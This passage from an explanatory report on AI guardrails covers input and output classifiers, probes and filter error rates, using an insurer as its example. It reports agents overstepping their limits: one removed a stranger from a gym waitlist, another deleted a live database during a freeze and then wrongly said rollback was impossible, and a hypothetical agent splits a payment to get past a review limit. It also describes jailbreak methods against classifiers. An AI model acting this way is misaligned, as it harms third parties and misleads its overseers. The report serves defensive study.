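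Access controls are useful even when nobody is attacking. Suppose the insurer gives its staff an approved assistant and keeps every conversation in a shared log. A handler who pastes in the burglary report has followed the rules, but anyone who can open the log can now read it, including colleagues who are not working on the claim. With retrieval, the assistant itself can also show staff files they should not see.

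A content filter would not have helped the handler with the nine-page report. She was using another company's chatbot, so the text never passed through the insurer's own filters. That company's filters would have been checking a request to summarise a document, which is among the most common uses of a chatbot. The report was accurate and lawful, and the harm came entirely from where it was sent. Software that looks for personal data is better suited to the task and can recognise a card number fairly reliably, but a sentence about a faulty back door has no fixed format to search for.

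The insurer should first give staff an approved tool that does the same job well, on terms that limit how long the provider keeps the text and what it may do with it. The handler wanted a summary before her call and had no attachment to the free chatbot. The insurer then has to find out which tools people are using. ComplexDiscovery recommends starting with that step rather than a policy, since a memo on acceptable use "does not find the analyst pasting customer records into a consumer chatbot". It suggests checking network traffic, browser records, sign-on logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. These checks cover the insurer's own equipment, so they will miss a handler who photographs the screen with her phone, which is one more reason to make the approved tool convenient.

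### An agent that takes a route nobody wanted

In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported that a man it called Andrew had asked an AI agent to book his gym classes. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, gives the details. Andrew was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that lets a language model carry out tasks through other software. The agent got round the gym's booking limits and reserved classes months ahead. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him up. It removed the person in first place, then told him it had "tested this" and he was now third. When he asked it to put the other customer back, it said it could not.

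Almost all of this comes from Andrew, who showed ABC News his exchange with the agent. He works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, and many readers doubted his story for that reason. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice about the case the day after the report, but the notice cites ABC News and mentions no investigation by the directorate. Later retellings have introduced errors. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System* reports that Andrew took first place, which contradicts the agent's message. The story is plausible, but it is a single reported case, and no technical record of it is public.

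The Australian Signals Directorate describes the agent's behaviour as specification gaming, in which an agent finds a shortcut or loophole that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended. One way to make this precise is to sort the possible routes to a goal into three sets. Let S be the routes that satisfy the request as worded, P the routes that the surrounding software permits, and W the routes that the user would accept. The agent can succeed by any route in both S and P, and the dangerous ones are those outside W:

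(S ∩ P) \ W

Removing a stranger from the list satisfied the request to move Andrew up. The booking software allowed it because it did not check whether a cancellation came from the person who held the place. Andrew would not have accepted this, but he hadn't thought to rule it out. People leave most such limits unstated because another person would take them for granted. A receptionist given the same request would have known not to remove another member.

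Andrew's case also shows how easily an agent can turn a question into an action. He asked whether the agent could move him up, and it found out by trying on the live system. The attempt could not be undone. A person can often judge that something would work without doing it, but an agent with access to the real system and no test copy may have no other way to be certain.

Peter Steinberger, the creator of OpenClaw, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies usually refuse to behave like this. He gave no figures, and according to the same article, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI had all recently reported that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. More frequent refusals help, but deployers should not rely on them.

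A case from July 2025 suggests that writing longer instructions would not fully solve the problem of unstated limits, because agents can also violate limits that have been stated. Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from Replit, whose software lets people build applications by describing what they want. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, and the agent had instructions not to proceed without human approval.

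The evidence here is better than in the gym case. Lemkin described the events in public posts as they happened, and Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The cause is less certain. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it generated a confession saying it had panicked after its queries came back empty. Many news reports repeated this, but a language model asked to explain a failure will write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what happened. According to NDTV, Masad promised a post-mortem to determine exactly what had gone wrong, so Replit evidently did not think the confession had established the cause.

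The Replit deletion looks more like a mistake combined with a failure to follow instructions than like specification gaming. The gym agent got Andrew what he had asked for, whereas deleting the database achieved nothing Lemkin wanted and broke a limit he had stated explicitly. In terms of the three sets, Lemkin's instructions had narrowed S, but P still included the live database. The agent had the means to delete it, and the freeze was only an instruction, which the agent could fail to follow.

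In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him a rollback, which restores an earlier copy of the data, was impossible. He tried one anyway and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data he could still recover. He later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the claim.

A filter for harmful content would not have caught either case. A request to cancel a booking looks the same whether it comes from the person who holds the booking or from someone else's agent. Developers often delete test databases, and the command looks the same when the database is live. The harm depended on whose booking it was and which database the agent was connected to, and the wording of the commands showed neither.

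Conventional software controls would have stopped both. The gym's supplier needed to check that each cancellation came from the customer who had made the booking, as any website that handles bookings should. Replit needed to keep its agent away from live data, and within days Masad announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends that a person review and approve agents' actions. Such a review might have saved the stranger's place on the waiting list if Andrew had seen what the agent was about to do and not just a request to "update booking".

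The insurer could meet the same problem at stage C without anything going visibly wrong. A handler asks the agent to settle a plumber's invoice for £1,400. The payment software refuses anything above £500, so the agent sends £500, £500 and £400. Every payment is within the limit, the plumber receives what he is owed, and the handler is pleased. But the insurer set the limit so that a person would review larger sums, and nobody has reviewed this one. The payment software should add up the agent's payments on each claim and refuse any that would take the total above £500.

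## How do input and output classifiers and the other common guardrails work?

A customer tells the insurer's stage A assistant that a pipe has dripped since spring and burst last night. She gives a card number for the excess, the part of a claim that the customer pays, and asks whether she is covered and whether she has to mention the drip. The last question could be the start of a false claim, or she may not know what the form requires.

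### One message, layer by layer

The insurer's application first runs the checks that need the least computation. It counts how many messages she has sent in the past minute and measures the length of this one, and it rejects the message if either number is over a limit. Next, pattern rules search for text with a fixed shape, such as a web address or a banned phrase. They are fast and predictable, but they miss anything worded in a way nobody anticipated. The *Release Notes* for NeMo Guardrails, an open-source guardrail library from the chipmaker NVIDIA, list pattern rules for incoming messages, retrieved passages and replies.

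Pattern rules can detect some kinds of personal data. A card number, for example, has a standard length and a check digit, so a short program can find one. Detecting names and addresses requires a trained model that labels each stretch of text as a name, a street and so on. An application can replace a customer's card number with a placeholder before sending the message to the model provider, which keeps the number out of the provider's logs.

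An input classifier then estimates how likely it is that the customer wants help with fraud. The message scores 0.62, below the insurer's blocking threshold of 0.80, so it goes through. The application adds the system prompt, which contains an instruction to ask customers for accurate accounts of damage. The model's training may also make it refuse a plain request for help with a lie. The insurer cannot set a threshold for either of these safeguards, because both depend on how the model processes the whole context window, including whatever the customer typed.

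The model replies that the policy covers sudden bursts but not slow leaks, and that she should report the drip. An output classifier checks this reply for unauthorised promises of cover. A separate check compares the reply with the policy wording. This kind of check might have caught the chatbot's mistake in the Air Canada case. Microsoft sells one as groundedness detection. According to Open Exam Prep's study guide *Prompt Shields and Adversarial Attack Detection*, it flags output that the source material does not support. Such a check cannot detect that the source itself is out of date.

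Format validation comes last. Ordinary software confirms that the reply has the expected structure, for instance that the clause number it cites exists.

A layer that finds a problem can block the text, redact part of it or escalate it to a person. Redaction suits card numbers. Blocking is easy to build, but it would give a customer with a flooded kitchen only a stock apology. The insurer escalates this reply to a claims handler because it could affect whether the claim succeeds.

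Some products run these checks at the same time. *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, explains that the service evaluates a message against all the configured policies in parallel to save time. If the message fails, the customer gets a preset reply and the deployer pays only for the check. If the model's reply fails, the deployer also pays for the discarded reply. NVIDIA offers an option called speculative generation, which runs the input checks while the main model is already generating its answer. This hides the delay but wastes computation when the checks reject the message.

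The insurer also has to decide what happens when a check crashes or times out. Letting the message through means an outage can remove a guardrail without anyone noticing, while blocking it means an outage makes the chat unavailable. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* describe a fix that lets its software distinguish a policy block from an error in the check, and a deployer should log the two separately.

### How a classifier is made

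Building a classifier starts with a written policy. The insurer's version would forbid help with inventing or exaggerating a loss. It should also state what the assistant may discuss, such as how to describe damage or what happens if a customer gets a date wrong, because honest questions on these subjects can sound suspicious. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did this for questions about weapons. Anthropic's policy, called a constitution, lists harmless categories such as high-school chemistry alongside harmful ones such as purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers consider the harmless list essential for limiting unnecessary refusals.

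The next step is to collect examples and label each one as allowed or forbidden. People can label real messages, but an insurer that has not launched has none. Sharma and colleagues generated theirs instead:

1. A model trained to be helpful, without the usual training to refuse, wrote questions across the policy's categories.
2. The same model wrote harmful and harmless replies to them, and another model removed any refusals that had slipped in.
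3. Software produced variants by translating and paraphrasing the text and by applying known jailbreak techniques.
4. A language model, given descriptions of known jailbreaks, generated new attacks.
5. The researchers added large pools of harmless text, which they collected from contractors and not from users.

Training on these examples adjusts a language model to produce a score, usually between 0 and 1. Someone still has to choose the threshold at which the application acts. Documentation from Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, describes a typical arrangement in which the application uses Microsoft's text moderation and blocks a request if its severity score in any category reaches the configured threshold. If the insurer lowered its own threshold from 0.80 to 0.60, it would catch more fraud but also refuse the customer with the dripping pipe.

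Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds for their input and output classifiers together, by solving

maximise TPR(t₁, t₂) subject to FPR(t₁, t₂) ≤ limit

where t₁ and t₂ are the two thresholds, TPR is the share of jailbreaks caught, and FPR is the share of harmless items wrongly flagged, or false positives. They applied several limits at once. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, the classifiers could add at most half a percentage point of refusals. The limits were looser, at 5%, for single questions from WildChat and for OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

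A low refusal rate means little without the matching share of harmful messages caught, since anyone can lower refusals by raising the threshold.

### Trained classifiers, policy readers and probes

Llama Guard 4 is a trained classifier that a deployer can run on a single graphics processor. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, Meta made it by cutting one of its Llama 4 models down to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and training the result on labelled text and images. The classifier covers 14 categories, from violent crime to false information about elections. It outputs "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the codes of the violated categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* calls it Meta's latest safeguard model and explains that deployers can rewrite the category descriptions in its prompt.

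The insurer would need to do that because one default category is specialised financial, medical or legal advice, and an accurate explanation of a policy exclusion could easily fall under it.

In Meta's own test, Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English replies and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones. Across seven other languages, it caught 43% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 3% of safe ones. Meta warns that judging some categories, including defamation, requires current factual knowledge, and that prompt injection may work on the classifier because it is itself a language model. Independent tests are better for comparing such filters.

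OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads the deployer's written policy each time it classifies something, so the deployer can add a rule by editing the policy, without retraining the model. The model reasons in writing about how the policy applies, then gives a verdict. It can classify users' messages, models' replies or whole chats, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard enables developers to build safer AI*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) covers two versions, both text-only and with published weights.

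OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the model for subtle subjects, for developers with too few examples to train a good classifier, and for uses where an explained decision matters more than speed. But according to OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard*, a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better, and the model's reasoning can be slow and expensive. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that OpenAI has devoted up to 16% of total compute to safety reasoning in some recent launches.

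A probe is much cheaper because it reuses work the main model has already done. As a model processes each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score:

score = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, for which the probe needs 2 × 46 × 4,096, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, about 21,000 times as many.

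| | Small trained classifier | Model that reads the policy | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of its rules | Labelled examples | The policy text, at run time | Labelled examples |
| Changing a rule | New examples and more training | Edit the policy | New examples and more training |
| Added cost | One run of a small model | One run of a larger model, plus its written reasoning | Almost none |
| Who can install it | Any deployer | Any deployer | Whoever runs the main model |

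The insurer can't use a probe (last row) because it rents a hosted model and has no access to the model's activations. It could start with a policy reader, since it has a policy but no examples. Once claims handlers have corrected a few thousand of the policy reader's verdicts, the insurer can use the corrected verdicts to train a smaller, faster model.

### Checking a reply while it streams

Most chat windows display a reply as the model generates it. If the application checks the complete reply before displaying it, the user has to wait with nothing to read. If it checks the text as it arrives, it may have to judge a sentence without seeing the next one, which could change its meaning.

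Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the documentation for a product that routes traffic to models, describes a common compromise. The software collects the reply in batches and releases each batch once the guardrail allows it. If the guardrail blocks a batch, the customer sees a preset message and the stream ends, but the software does not recall the batches it has already released. Smaller batches shorten the wait but give the classifier less text to judge each time.

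The insurer's output check might pass the opening "Yes, your policy covers burst pipes" two batches before the exclusion for slow leaks arrives. If the stream breaks in between, the customer is left with a false answer. The insurer should therefore hold replies to questions about cover until they are complete, and stream other replies.

Anthropic's output classifier produces a score at every token, estimating whether the complete reply will be harmful. Training it is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two training examples begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for that shared paragraph towards 0.5, although nothing in it is harmful.

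Cunningham and colleagues deal with this in their probe by making two changes. They average the raw score z, the value before σ, over 16 tokens, so that one odd word cannot stop a reply. They then weight the training error at each position t by

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄)

where z̄ is the averaged score and the sum runs over all positions in the exchange. A position with an averaged score of 4 gets about 3,000 times the weight of one at −4. The probe can therefore score the harmless opening as harmless at almost no penalty, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange costs a great deal. When they tested the changes separately, each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best.

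The software that stops the stream needs testing too. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, the output classifier flagged the reply to one attack, but an implementation error let the tester receive up to 128 more tokens. As a result, the attack seemed to have defeated the classifiers completely.

### What current products inspect

The products that deployers most often meet cover different parts of this sequence, and their names do not make the differences obvious.

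| Product | What it inspects | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | Users' messages and models' replies, including images with text | Return a verdict and category codes |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | Any text the deployer submits, judged against the deployer's policy | Return a verdict with its reasoning |
| NeMo Guardrails (NVIDIA) | Messages, retrieved passages, tool inputs and results, replies | Run the deployer's choice of checks, then reject or alter the text |
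| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails (AWS) | Messages and replies, for harmful content, banned topics and words, and personal data | Block or mask |
| Prompt Shields (Microsoft) | Users' messages for jailbreaks; documents and tool results for hidden instructions | Annotate or block |

Llama Guard and gpt-oss-safeguard only return verdicts, so the deployer has to write the software that acts on them. NeMo Guardrails is software of this kind, and it can drop a retrieved passage before the model reads it or mask sensitive data in it, as NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* explains. Version 0.22.0 added output checks on streamed replies and updated guidance for a connector to a personal-data recogniser, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

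Output checks can miss an agent's tool calls. NVIDIA's *Tool Calling* describes a format check that confirms a tool call names an allowed tool and has arguments of the right type. Checks on the reply's text run afterwards, but a response that contains only tool calls skips them. At stage C, a request to pay a plumber could therefore pass through without any output classifier checking it. The format check would confirm that the amount is a number, but controls outside these filters would have to check whether the insurer owes the plumber that amount.

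Bedrock Guardrails does not inspect the intermediate reasoning that some models write before they answer, according to AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, so a deployer that shows this reasoning to customers is showing them unfiltered text. AWS also updates the models behind its filters automatically and advises customers to keep testing. The insurer's fraud filter could therefore start behaving differently even though nobody at the insurer has changed anything, and the insurer would detect this only by regularly running a standing set of test messages.

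Prompt Shields looks for attempts to manipulate the model, and Microsoft separates those typed by users from those hidden in third-party content. It does not check whether a reply is harmful or true. If the insurer chooses "annotate", the system records a detection but lets the text through, so the insurer can measure false alarms on its own traffic before it starts blocking. Spotlighting, a preview feature that is off by default, re-encodes documents so that the main model treats them as less trustworthy than instructions. This makes documents longer and so more expensive to process, and the model occasionally mentions the encoding to a customer.

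### Anthropic's two-stage design

Anthropic has published the drawbacks of its constitutional classifiers in more detail than is usual for a commercial filter. The company built them to stop universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most harmful questions in a field, in this case chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Sharma and colleagues estimate that testers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, for rewards of up to $15,000. None of the testers' 113 reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

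To make a usable version, the researchers greatly expanded the list of harmless categories, reset the thresholds and trained the classifiers from a smaller model. In automated tests with a policy on chemical weapons, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without the classifiers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations, which was not a statistically significant increase. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, which is a lot when it applies to every message and almost none are about weapons.

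Later tests also exposed two weaknesses in checking messages and replies separately. Attackers could scatter a harmful request in harmless-looking pieces for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only when read with the request. These methods made the model less capable. Its accuracy on a set of hard science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and to 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find versions that weaken the model less.

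Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which scores the reply together with the conversation that led to it. It was harder to fool but cost 50% more than the older pair. To recover the cost they split the work into two stages. A cheap check screens everything and escalates suspicious exchanges to a better classifier, and only the better classifier can cause a refusal. The average cost per exchange is

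cost = c₁ + e × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the screen, c₂ the cost of the better classifier, and e the share of exchanges escalated. In their first two-stage system, the screen was a model about a third the size of the better classifier and escalated about 10% of traffic, which gives 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43. Replacing that model with a probe brings c₁ close to zero. The probe escalated 5.5%, so the cost falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth.

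For escalated exchanges, the final system combines the raw scores of the probe (weighted 55%) and the classifier (45%). This works better than either score alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

| System | Computing cost (older pair = 100) | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
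| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small model as screen | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, probe as screen | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The refusal rate for the final system comes from a trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Out of a million queries, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. The probe therefore raises about a hundred false alarms for each refusal. That would be intolerable if the probe refused people directly, but each alarm only triggers another check.

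Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that refusals of harmless queries fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, and that added computation fell from 23.7% to roughly 1%. The gains are real, but these comparisons overstate them. The 0.38% and the 0.05% come from different policies, models and samples of traffic. Compared with Cunningham and colleagues' rebuilt version of the older design, the new system reduced refusals by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%, and both intermediate systems refused fewer queries than the final one. The 0.05% is also a share of all queries, including harmful ones, so the rate of wrongful refusals should be slightly lower.

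The cost percentages have different bases. The 23.7% is relative to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 1% to Claude Opus 4.0, which belongs to a more expensive line, so the same check would add a larger percentage to a cheaper model. The table gives a more dependable comparison, with the cost falling from 100 to 3.5 on a common scale. Some of that reduction came from newer models and better engineering. In the first two-stage system, for example, the updated classifier alone cut the cost by a factor of 3, out of a total factor of 5.4.

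The evidence that the final system is harder to break than the older pair is weaker than the table suggests. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older pair in 695,000 queries, and one in the final system in 198,000. At the older rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up about 3.7. If discoveries are independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even in a system as easy to break as the older pair. No tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the reward programme used automated tools and considerable effort to find some for the version with a small model as its screen.

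An average refusal rate also doesn't show who gets refused. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, and Sharma and colleagues had already found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions. A chemistry teacher is therefore likely to be refused far more often than one time in 2,000. The insurer's customers rarely ask about such subjects, so these classifiers will hardly ever refuse them, but they also won't catch a false claim or a wrong answer about cover. To filter those, the insurer has to write the content policy, gather the examples and choose the thresholds itself.

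## How well do the filters perform?

An insurer that sets its own threshold has to decide which mistakes it would rather make. Three measures describe a filter's mistakes:

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the filter flags.
- The false negative rate is the share of hostile messages that it lets through.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are hostile.

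A vendor can measure the two error rates on a test set. Precision also depends on how many hostile messages the deployer receives, so the precision measured in the vendor's test rarely matches the deployer's.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one message in 1,000 is hostile, and a filter catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 1,000,000 messages:

| | Hostile | Harmless | Total |
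|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is therefore

950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) ≈ 8.7%

and more than nine alarms in ten concern an innocent customer. Better detection would hardly help. If the filter caught every hostile message, precision would rise only to 9.1%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to about 49%.

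*PIDS-Bench* (2026) gives the same calculation for two real detectors of prompt injection. If one item in ten contained an injection, 89% of one detector's alarms and 81% of the other's would be correct. At one in 1,000, those figures would fall to 7.0% and 3.8%.

At these rates, the insurer's 20,000 questions a year would include about 20 hostile ones. The filter would catch 19 of them and raise about 200 false alarms, or roughly four a week. A claims handler can easily read four messages a week, but a filter that blocks automatically would turn away about 200 honest customers a year.

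### Wrongful refusals

Measured false-alarm rates are often higher than the 1% in this example. *HE-Guardrail* (2026) reports that Llama Guard rejected 33 of 1,805 harmless prompts, or 1.8%. In *PGuard* (2026), versions of a new filter stopped 3.7% to 5.1% of ordinary text queries and 2.3% to 2.8% of ordinary replies. At 5%, the million messages above would produce about 50,000 false alarms, and precision would fall below 2%.

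Filters do worse still on harmless requests that sound harmful. On two collections of such requests, *PGuard* reports average refusal rates of 6% to 15% for its own versions and 22% for one competitor. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) gives the example of a question that uses the word "kill" about a computer process. The filter it proposes still flagged 4.8% of such requests. A household insurer receives many of these requests because its customers write in about burglaries, arson and injuries, so a general filter for violent crime could refuse the people who most need to make a claim.

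A prompt-injection detector that rarely raises false alarms on one kind of text may raise many on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measured false alarms from several detectors. One of them, ProtectAI v2, flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of e-mails, but 30.1% of the harmless tool results in one test of agents and 66.9% in another. Because a task usually involves several tool results, the detector would have stopped 69.1% of tasks in the first agent test. Other detectors flagged almost nothing, and those that did well in one agent test tended to do well in the other. The insurer should therefore run candidate filters on a sample of its own traffic before it buys one.

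Extending a filter to more kinds of content also tends to increase wrongful refusals. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) points out that attackers can exploit this. An attacker who cannot get a harmful answer from a system may still be able to make it refuse ordinary requests.

### Setting a limit on false alarms in advance

Deployers usually choose a threshold that gives an acceptable false positive rate on a test set, and hope that the rate holds in use. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, tested a method that gives a guarantee under stated conditions. It works as follows:

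1. Fix the classifier, so that nobody changes it afterwards.
2. Use it to score n messages that are known to be legitimate.
3. For each new message, count how many of those n scored at least as high. Call this number k.
4. Flag the message if (1 + k) ÷ (n + 1) is no greater than the chosen limit.

With 2,000 legitimate messages and a limit of 1%, the filter flags a new message only if at most 19 of the 2,000 scored at least as high. If the new message is also legitimate and resembles the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking. The chance that it lands in the top 20 and is flagged is therefore 20 ÷ 2,001, or just under 1%, however good or bad the classifier is.

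Bista and colleagues tried the method on phishing and spam e-mail, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. With an ordinary threshold, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4.0% of legitimate e-mails. The new method reduced this to 0.8%, but detection also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, false alarms fell from 1.5% to 0.1% and detection from 88.7% to 56.4%, which the researchers consider too low to use. GPT-4o gave only ten distinct scores, so meeting the target required a large change in the threshold. BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, gave 1,176 distinct scores, and its detection rate barely fell.

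The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that new legitimate messages are statistically like the ones used to set the threshold. When the researchers set BERT's threshold with legitimate e-mail from one archive and tested it on another, false alarms rose to 2.1%. The insurer would face a similar problem after a flood, when thousands of customers write about the same unusual damage. It would also have to repeat the procedure after any change to the classifier, which is difficult if the vendor updates the filter automatically, as AWS does.

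The guarantee also covers only the average across legitimate messages. Suppose 95% of the insurer's customers write in English, and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of their messages and 10.5% of messages from the other 5%. The overall rate is 1.0%, which meets the insurer's target.

### Other languages and added delay

In languages other than English, filters can miss harmful text or flag harmless text. In Meta's test, Llama Guard 4 caught fewer harmful replies in other languages than in English, but also raised fewer false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the opposite risk, that a classifier learns to give any text in a non-Latin script a higher "unsafe" score. Its developers built their training data to prevent this and checked their progress on a public benchmark in 17 languages.

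*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) studied the refusals built into models, rather than separate filters, across 61 model configurations and 10 languages. It found that safety gets worse outside English, but 22 configurations were easier to break in English than in languages with little training data. So the insurer cannot assume which languages are weakest, and it needs harmless and hostile test messages in every language its customers commonly use.

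Delay depends mainly on how much text the filter has to generate. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that outputs a single token as its verdict. Its median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, depending on load, and 90% of checks took no more than about 60 milliseconds. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a filter for agents that generates about 195 tokens per check and takes 0.6 seconds. With about four checks per task, it added 2.5 seconds, or 7% of the total time.

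Small delays also accumulate when a filter checks a reply as it streams. In *ADTGuard* (2026), checking each token took about 2.3 milliseconds, which lengthened a 1,024-token reply from 19.3 to 21.7 seconds. A customer would hardly notice any of these delays in a single chat, but they matter more when one request passes through several filters in sequence.

### Familiar attacks and new ones

Developers may have trained a filter on the same public attacks that testers use to evaluate it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten open guard models on 1,445 English prompts. Public collections supplied 1,300 of the prompts. The other 145 were new, and most of them were harmful requests presented as business or research work. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate model overall, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on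 the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. The smallest fall among the ten models was 6.5 percentage points.

These figures exaggerate the problem for some models. About 500 of the familiar prompts were harmless, compared with only about 10 of the new ones. A guard that lets nearly everything through gets the harmless prompts right, so it scores better on the familiar set even if it catches harmful requests equally often in both. The share of harmful prompts that each model caught can be worked out approximately from Young's percentages:

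| Guard model | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, familiar | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–45% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |

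Llama Guard 3 8B caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so its apparent 26-point loss does not reflect a drop in detection. For the three most accurate models, the fall is real and large. They may have learned the public attacks, or the new prompts may have been harder, and the study cannot separate these explanations. The new set is also small, with a margin of error of about eight points. Even so, a deployer should expect a filter that catches 90% of attacks on a public benchmark to catch a much smaller share of attacks of a new kind.

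Young also found that two of the guards sometimes answered the prompt instead of classifying it, one in 13.6% of its responses and the other in 11.1%. An application that only looks for the word "unsafe" would let those prompts through. It should treat any output other than a valid verdict as an error.

Tests can give opposite results on whether a filter is too strict or too lenient. In Young's test, Google's two ShieldGemma models allowed more than 94% of harmless prompts but caught less than half of the harmful ones. *TRACE* (2026), which compared 18 guard models, reports that the ShieldGemma models block far too much safe content. The difference may come from the test items or from the instructions given to the guard. Young changed the smaller ShieldGemma model's accuracy by up to 20.7 points by changing only its prompt template.

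Tests like these can only find failures on the prompts that someone tries. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, instead tried to prove that a classifier flags everything in a whole region of harmful content. They trained three classifiers and fed each one 10,000 toxic statements. For every statement, they recorded the list of numbers that the classifier computes just before its final step, and then drew a multidimensional box around all the resulting points. The final score rises with a weighted sum of those numbers, so the lowest possible sum in the box is

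z = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ is the weight on dimension i, lᵢ and uᵢ are the lower and upper sides of the box, and b is a constant. If even this point scores above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box. None of the three classifiers passed, whether the researchers used one large box or several smaller ones.

This result is less surprising than it sounds, because some of the toxic statements inside the boxes already scored below the threshold, and a box containing even one such statement can never pass. The researchers also tried a looser check, which modelled the statements as bell-shaped clusters and calculated how much of the harmful content each classifier would score above the threshold. The share was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama 3.1 8B and 55% for one based on BERT.

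In an ordinary test on 200 items, however, the Llama classifier was the best of the three and GPT-2 the worst, so these percentages are a poor basis for choosing a filter. Lowering BERT's threshold raised its figure to 100%, but BERT then flagged 59 of the 100 harmless items in the test. The method also covers only toxicity and only the classifier's final step. Deployers can't yet buy a filter with a useful proof that it catches harmful text.

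### Why layers do not simply multiply

If one filter misses 10% of attacks, adding another that also misses 10% seems to leave 1%. This is true only if their mistakes are independent. If both miss the same attacks, the pair still misses 10%. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two filters that read the same input:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

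Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If both rates are 10%, the formula becomes 0.01 + 0.09ρ, so a correlation of 0.5 leaves 5.5% of attacks undetected.

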